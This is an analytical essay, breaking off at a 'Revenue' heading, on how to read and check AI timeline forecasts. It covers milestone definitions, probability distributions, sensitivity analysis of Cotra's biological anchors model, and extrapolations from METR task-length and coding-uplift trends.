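# Whether long-range AI timeline forecasts should inform present decisions

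## What AI timeline forecasts say and which decisions they bear on

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as taking over the work of software engineers or transforming the world economy. Researchers have published such forecasts since at least the 1980s. The more careful ones assign probabilities to a range of dates instead of giving a single year.

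People consult these forecasts because many choices are worth making only if there is enough time for them to work. A legislator has to decide whether to regulate the most capable AI systems this session or wait for better evidence. A funder can back a two-year project or spend ten years building a new field. A researcher may have to choose between patching today's systems and doing foundational work, and a student between taking a job now and starting a doctorate that ends in the 2030s. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that doctorates, new fields and foundational research are usually worth less than quicker options over three years but can be worth far more over a longer period.

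In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Half a year earlier, the experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, provided it comes before 2100. Some of the 23-year gap reflects disagreement about the pace of progress, and some exists because the two groups were forecasting different events.

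### Fixing the event

The broadest milestone in use is transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later acknowledged, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. The term is easy to misunderstand because business writers call AI transformative for much smaller effects, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), judged to fall far short of Karnofsky's threshold.

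In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives more concrete signs of a civilisational shift: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from ours, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this level because plans still in progress when AI reaches it are likely to be badly disrupted.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that is as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work, but people disagree about nearly every part of that definition. Early in 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made similar claims after the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6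 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much more demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because definitions differ this much, two people can agree about what existing models can do while one says AGI is here and the other expects it in 2050.

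Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has largely dropped the term AGI in favour of narrower events inside AI companies. The group's August 2026 update defines the Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues place the Superhuman AI Researcher later, roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The two differ in research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also caps computing power at 5% of the company's supply for the coder and 1% for the researcher, so that an AI cannot meet either definition just by using a lot of it.

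A company could pass either test and still employ people. Ajeya Cotra explains why on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans left. Farm output would fall to zero, however good the tractors are. Cotra defines adequacy as the point when machines alone can first produce anything. Parity comes when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the machine play worse. In these terms, the Automated Coder is a parity test for coding, so a forecast of when it will arrive does not predict when programmers will stop being useful.

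Cotra guesses that AI will reach adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. A forecaster could therefore answer "about two years" or "about five" to what sounds like the same question without changing their view of the technology. Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

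The conditions attached to a date need to be read just as carefully. In its August update, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. It now forecasts the second. This matters a great deal to the legislator, because a date that assumes no slowdown does not apply if the legislature imposes one.

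### Peak, median and the long tail

Once the event and the conditions are fixed, a forecaster can divide 100% probability among the possible dates and "never". The table shows an invented forecast made at the end of 2026. Within each of the longer periods, the probability is spread evenly over the years.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
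| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 7% | 49% |
| 2032 | 6% | 55% |
| 2033–2036 | 15% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 14% | 84% |
| 2047–2066 | 10% | 94% |
| 2067–2106 | 6% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, but the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year is only 22%. The median is 2032, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, which weights each date by its probability, is about 2038. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, in 2028, to the 90th, in 2058, leaving a 20% chance that the milestone arrives outside it.

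The mean is sensitive to the latest dates in a forecast. Moving the last 6% of the probability a century later raises the mean to 2044 but leaves the peak and the median unchanged. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no mean date, which is a good reason to quote medians.

Real forecasts have much the same shape. Ord reproduces in his Forethought essay a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its peak was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030 and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier.)

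Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that this median had moved later by the time they published.

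Nearly all timeline distributions rise steeply and then have a long tail of late dates. Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, is an extreme case. His median was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was five years earlier, in mid-2027, and his 90th percentile was more than fifty years later, in 2085.

Part of the explanation is simply that a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before tomorrow but can be late by any amount. The rest is that progress may slow. Computing power and research staff have been growing fast, but the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth will slow soon as companies run into limits on chips, investment, recruits and energy. When growth is slower, the same uncertainty about how much more progress a milestone requires means more years of uncertainty about its date. Suppose, using invented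 rates, that effective compute (the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows tenfold every year until 2030 and tenfold every four years afterwards. A forecaster who cannot tell whether a milestone needs one more tenfold increase is then unsure by one year if the increase falls before 2030, and by four years if it falls after. The AI Futures Project gave a reader a similar explanation of why evidence for later dates can leave a forecaster less certain.

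Forecasters also add time for things they have not thought of. Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than his model's output, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

### Where the dates come from

Forecasters arrive at such distributions in three main ways:

- Some compare computation with biology, asking what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it, which is how Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarises the method.
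- Others take a measured trend, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete or the revenue of AI companies, and extend it to a level that they think corresponds to the milestone.
- The third way is to collect the judgement of many experts or practised forecasters and pool it.

In practice people mix them. The members of the AI Futures Project run a trend model and then adjust its output by intuition.

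### Being right and being useful

Muehlhauser (2019) begins *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* by asking how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be and how much we should rely on them. These questions are easy to confuse. A forecast is accurate if events bear out its stated probabilities, but it is relevant to a decision only if a different forecast, within the range that the evidence allows, would lead to a different choice.

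A forecast can be accurate and still useless to a particular person. If a student would take the same degree whether transformative AI comes in 2029 or 2055, a better forecast would not help her choose. In other cases, a very rough forecast may be enough to act on. When Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and he did not need a median estimate. Much of his case would probably still hold if the true figure were 5%, and it would be stronger at 40%.

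The funder choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year programme is in a harder position. The invented forecast gives a 70% chance that the milestone arrives before the ten-year programme ends in 2036. If the right figure were 20%, the programme would look much better, so an error in the forecast could lead the funder to make the wrong choice. Open Philanthropy later had Cotra draft a long report on the timing of transformative AI, and in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) she discussed how such work might influence Open Philanthropy's grants.

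Each of these people also needs a different number from the same forecast. A student who would finish a doctorate at the end of 2031 needs the probability of arrival by then, which is 49%. A legislator who expects another opportunity to pass a law at the end of 2028 needs the probability of arrival by that date, which is 22%. Neither of them can get these figures from the median of 2032 alone.

Treating a forecast's accuracy and its relevance as the same question can also give people an excuse not to prepare. Ord expects many ministers who hear that experts cannot rule out a late date to plan as if that date were certain. He compares them to a mayor who is told that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor is right that an eruption is unlikely, but that does not settle whether to prepare an evacuation.

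How accurate a forecast can be depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Muehlhauser, in line with common usage, counts a forecast as long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead. Whether an AI timeline forecast is long-range therefore depends on the date predicted, so someone who expects the milestone in 2027 is making a short-range forecast, while someone who expects it in 2050 is making a long-range one. A question can also move from one category to the other as time passes and opinions change. Around 2020, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AGI about fifty years away, and within five years that had fallen to about five. For Lifland and his colleagues, the long-range question of 2020 is now a question about next year. The dates given in some much older forecasts are also approaching. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level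 AGI by 2028 since 2001, and Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 in 1999.

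## Checking a compute-based forecast: the biological anchors model

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil and Legg got their dates using a method of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

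In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) by estimating how much computation it would take to train and when a developer could afford it. Her median was near 2050. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt mention a 2023 survey in which only people's own "inside view" ranked above her report as an influence on their timelines.

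Nobody can yet show that Cotra's 2050 forecast is wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give that year for their demanding definition of AGI. But she published all her inputs, and we can now check several of them against six years of data.

### How much computation

Cotra counts in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. For her main estimates she multiplied three quantities:

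training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. H, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of stretches of length H that training requires. Cotra put N at about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.

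She estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed ten times as many for a machine, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. With the usual ratio of operations to parameters, a network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That makes N about 6.5 × 10¹⁴.

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but she thought a transformative model might also have to learn how to pick up new skills quickly. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need horizons just as long. Developers might instead find shortcuts, such as having people reward steps that usually lead to good results. She therefore used three ranges for H: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. With a medium horizon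 of nine hours, multiplying the central values gives about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴.

(Her horizon length is a property of the training process. It is easy to confuse with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished AI can complete.)

She added three anchors that count computation or parameters differently, and kept 10% for the chance that all six were too low.

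| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
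| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ operations a second over a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because AI models need far more experience than children do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She then excluded the amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built transformative AI if those amounts were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ operations.

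She was sceptical of the genome anchor too. If a mouse's genome were a good guide, a little over $2 million would have been enough to train a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games, but nobody had done it.

To estimate the total computation in evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm. She multiplied 10²¹ creatures by 10⁴ operations per second for each creature and by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations.

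Some later accounts give different figures. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A visual summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The figures in the table match Cotra's text, and Ahuja and Schmidt also take 10⁴¹ as her estimate for the evolution anchor. They checked it by converting the sunlight that reaches the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a brain or a body, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both limits are close to her estimate, given how wide the distribution is.

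The model places 35% of its weight below the medium horizon and 35% above it, so the middle of the forecast is near 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3's training compute.

### When a developer could afford it

Three trends close the gap. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. These trends would multiply effective compute by about 1.32, 1.41 and 1.3 a year, or about 2.4 combined.

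If the rate is constant, the waiting time is:

years = log₁₀(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

The numerator is the number of factors of ten still needed, and the denominator is the number gained each year. Growth of 3.6x a year, for example, adds 0.556 of a factor of ten annually, so gaining twelve factors of ten takes about 22 years. At 10.7x a year, it takes about 12 years. The next table gives the years from 2020, starting at 10²³ operations.

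| Computation needed | At 2.4x a year | At 3.6x a year | At 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| 10³⁵ (middle of the forecast) | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 39 | 27 | 15 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 47 | 32 | 17 |

At Cotra's long-run rates, the middle row gives 2052, the same as the full model's median. The full model also gave a 10% chance by 2031 and 78% by 2100. The match is partly luck, because the full model also included a rapid build-up before 2025, which makes the date earlier, and ceilings on all three trends, which make it later.

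### What happened to the inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a successor to the biological anchors model for Open Philanthropy. He kept the idea of effective compute, and with it the assumption that AGI would come from scaling up existing methods. He added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement by taking over part of the research on chips and algorithms. Alexander says this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

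In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's model against growth rates measured by Epoch AI. He gives the model's original date for AI able to automate the whole economy as 2040, not 2043. Crox found that effective compute grew about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in Davidson's model, and that algorithmic progress ran at about 3x a year, compared with 1.3x.

Alexander, drawing on Crox, puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7x and says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x. The 3.6x figure looks too high, unless it includes the rapid build-up that Cotra expected before 2025. At 3.6x the formula gives 2042, ten years before her median. Alexander also uses 3.6x for the measured growth of physical computation alone, so the number may have been copied into the wrong column.

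He blames the late date almost entirely on algorithmic progress and thinks the forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well. Crox's figures suggest two errors of about the same size. Davidson's settings have the physical computation in the largest training runs growing about 1.9x a year, while Epoch AI measured 4x to 5x. Spending has not slowed since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, where Cotra had assumed 1.4x for training runs from 2025. (The company totals also cover the cost of serving customers, so the comparison is rough.)

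The error about algorithms is the more instructive, because Cotra had warned readers that she had thought about this input the least of her four main ones. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also noted that she had put most of her effort into the computation needed and comparatively little into the trends that would supply it. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early system fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task, which researchers cannot optimise for directly, than on a simple benchmark. If she had kept the 16 months, the formula would have given 2044.

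She also limited how much algorithmic progress could reduce the computation needed. For the medium horizon, the limit was a factor of a thousand by 2100. Progress of 3x a year would reach that limit in a little over six years.

Crox got a date of about 2030 from Davidson's model by changing more than its growth rates, although Alexander writes as if better growth rates were enough. Crox reports that Epoch AI's rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the computation needed, assuming 2022 algorithms, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He reasoned that the best models of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate perhaps 2.5% of AI research tasks, and then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times as much computation. Lowering the requirement alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then allowed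 for growth to slow as costs rose, and his scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, averaging about 2030.

So the 2.5% moved the date more than the growth rates did, even though the growth rates rested on much better evidence. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to think any of the anchors was very informative about machines. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers in 1920 could build aeroplanes that nobody could have built in 1900. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review, notes that Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own, though he offered even odds on 2030 in a bet that was not entirely serious.

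No such replacement has arrived. As Alexander points out, progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. But her model has no term for reasoning models, which since 2024 have improved results by computing for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He may be right, but the effect still means that training computation alone tracks what AI can do less well than it did in 2020.

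Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on how one classifies reasoning models. If the known route to AI would take until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to find a faster one, so an estimate for a single route is closer to a latest date than to a median. Epoch AI similarly calls the date for training one big model a "soft upper bound". Cotra agreed that her model probably underestimated the chance that transformative AI would have arrived by later dates.

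The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model rested on a simple assumption, that Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing) would continue. After enough decades, a developer could afford even the compute required by the evolution anchor. He mentioned almost in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper. He was right that a few inputs decided the result, but algorithms improved faster than Cotra had allowed, and companies raised their spending much faster than chip prices fell. The forecast failed on those inputs rather than on Moore's law.

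Cotra spread the computation needed over more than twenty orders of magnitude but used single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected to these fixed values and concluded that the model was overconfident. This criticism has held up best. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030. If Cotra had given equal weight to algorithmic progress of 1.3x and of 3x, the same requirement of 10³⁵ operations would have been met in either 2052 or 2036, and an early date would have looked far more likely.

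Alexander thinks Cotra got the structure right but some of the numbers wrong, and that correcting them gives dates close to what many forecasters now believe. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and her guesses about AI research are now a few years out. Alexander defends the odder anchors by saying that they cancel out. Because the weights are symmetrical, the estimate barely changes if one keeps only the medium horizon.

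This is a weak defence of the anchors. Two estimates can cancel without either being any good, and the same judgement produced the estimate in the middle. Another problem is how much freedom the model gives the person using it. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it appeared, entering values he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. To a sceptic, a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in is only a way of writing down intuitions. Kokotajlo accepts that intuition is central but says that working with the model changed his. Even on his account, the calculation shows where two forecasters disagree but not who is right.

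Alexander also goes too far when he says that events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He argues that AI already completes tasks that take people seconds but has not become transformative, which confuses the two meanings of horizon. Cotra's claim was that a brain-sized network could become transformative through short-horizon training on about 10³¹ operations. Six years of growth at 10.7x a year from 10²³ operations gives only about 10²⁹, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need. On these figures, nobody has yet tested Cotra's claim, but somebody could in about two years.

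### How fast algorithms really improve

The corrected forecasts depend heavily on the estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress. It comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a curve to language models from 2012 to 2023. The curve predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its year. They count the improvement associated with the year as algorithmic progress.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, gains that came from algorithms are attributed to data, and the measured rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If those companies use less data because their algorithms need less, the measured rate is too high. In his simulations,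 a true rate of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5.

One piece of evidence suggests that the 3x is too high. In experiments that keep algorithms fixed, the exponent for the benefit of extra data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found 0.04. The estimate of algorithmic progress divides by this exponent, so the published rate could be nine times too large. Taken literally, this correction would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x, and twelve orders of magnitude would take 20 years instead of 12. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models they studied.

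Other measurements point the opposite way. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the training computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Part of that drop may come from training on the output of stronger models, which the leading model can't do, so the figure probably overstates progress at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and estimated that the capability achieved with a fixed amount of computation rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, a sixteenfold range.

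Multiplying algorithms and computation as if they were independent may also be wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale. If that is typical, slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecast that slows only computation will understate the delay.

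### Finding the input that matters

Forecasters call the basic check a sensitivity analysis: change one input at a time, across the range that the evidence allows, and see how far the date moves. The formula is enough for a first attempt. Starting from Cotra's long-run rates and a date of 2052:

- Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year gives 2036.
- Raising the growth of physical computation to 3.6x a year gives 2038.
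- Replacing 10³⁵ operations with the short-horizon figure gives 2041, and the evolution anchor gives 2067.

All three inputs can move the date by more than ten years, but some are better known than others. Company accounts and chip sales give a fair idea of the growth in physical computation. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ several-fold. Nobody has measured the computation needed for transformative AI, and nobody can until a developer builds it or finds that a given amount is not enough. Readers can also check a forecaster's inputs against other people's. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares tournament superforecasters' estimates of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with Cotra's.

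The ranking depends on the starting point, so the exercise is worth repeating whenever the inputs change. The short-horizon and evolution anchors are 26 years apart at 2.4x a year but less than ten years apart at 10.7x, so at the higher rate the choice of anchor matters much less than it did in 2020.

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, so the input to examine is how long growth that fast can last. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy, which is now roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on all its computation. If that kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass the cap in about eighteen months, though no company puts its whole budget into one training run. If effective compute has grown 10.7x a year since 2020 and the requirement is 10³⁵ operations, compute reaches the requirement in 2032 at that pace. If growth slows to Cotra's 2.4x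 a year at the start of 2027, the date is about 2040.

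## Checking a trend extrapolation: task length, research speed-up and revenue

Forecasters who extrapolate trends start from something they can measure in today's AI, whereas Cotra had to estimate her main input from biology. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project has extended trends in the length of the tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and the revenue it earns.

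### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, produces the best-known series. Its researchers put together a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long skilled people take over each one. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the length of task that the AI completes half the time. (The AI itself may need far less time than that.)

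METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the model would still complete about a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. A company considering whether it could do without its engineers might care more about the 80% horizon, or a 99% one, than the 50% horizon.

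The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, which raised the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. METR had originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year. After the revision, *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at 10x a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

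### From a task length to a date

In the first version of the AI Futures Model, the forecaster chose a time horizon for the Automated Coder milestone, and the model converted it into the effective compute required. The model then simulated computing power, staff and research to estimate when the leading company would have that much. AI speeds up research in the simulation, so effective compute can grow faster as the milestone gets closer.

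Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and possibly no finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling coming more easily than the last.

A much simpler calculation shows roughly how much this matters. The table shows how many months it takes to get from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to each of three horizons that someone might choose for the milestone.

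| Horizon at the milestone | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | First doubling 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 27 | 14 | 12 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 52 | 27 | 20 |
| 100 working years | 98 | 51 | 28 |

The dates range from early 2027 to spring 2034. More data from METR would help us choose between the columns, but not between the rows.

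In a long 2025 critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the kind of curve in the last column. That model also gave a large weight to curves on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, here 36 months after the start, and the starting horizon hardly matters. If Opus 4.6's horizon had been 12 minutes instead of 12 hours, the one-year horizon would arrive only eight months later, compared with 21 months later on an ordinary exponential. Titotal thought *AI 2027* gave far too little justification for an assumption with so much influence on the date.

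Eli Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, though he and titotal still disagreed about method. For a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, he had set his own median at 2030, later than the model's date of December 2028. The later AI Futures Model lets users set how much easier or harder each doubling gets, which makes the assumption visible but doesn't settle the right value.

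### The speed-up to programmers

In August 2026 the group gave most weight to a different measurement, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The authors therefore subtract one and, in the simple version of the method, assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to the milestone = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

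Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone, and uplift minus one doubles every D months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were 2x now, 20x at the milestone and a doubling every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Each of the other rows changes one of these inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Date, from August 2026 |
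|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The level needed for the milestone matters much less here than it did for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x, which the authors think is a little too high, but using it delays the date by less than four months. The date depends more on how useful AI is to programmers today.

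Estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, of which coding is only a part. Kokotajlo combined these figures by judgement to get 2x. The lowest and highest figures give forecast dates two and a half years apart.

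The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff were using by the end of that period, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The authors concede that employees probably overestimate their uplift but argue that this wouldn't distort the trend much unless the bias had grown. But because the calculation subtracts one, small errors in low readings can change the trend substantially. If the true figure behind the 1.25x was 1.1x, uplift minus one doubled almost five times over the same period instead of 3.6 times.

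METR (2026) found a much slower trend when it asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The gain above 1x therefore has a doubling time of about seven months over the first interval and more than twenty over the second. Kokotajlo's calculation gives an Automated Coder in early 2029 using the first doubling time and late 2033 using the second. Respondents reported a larger effect on speed, a median of 3x, but METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. A programmer who works three times as fast may spend some of the time saved on work that wasn't worth doing before.

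METR also doubts that such answers mean much. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) objected that the staff survey had too few respondents and that the answer options were too coarse. The review also cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

### Revenue

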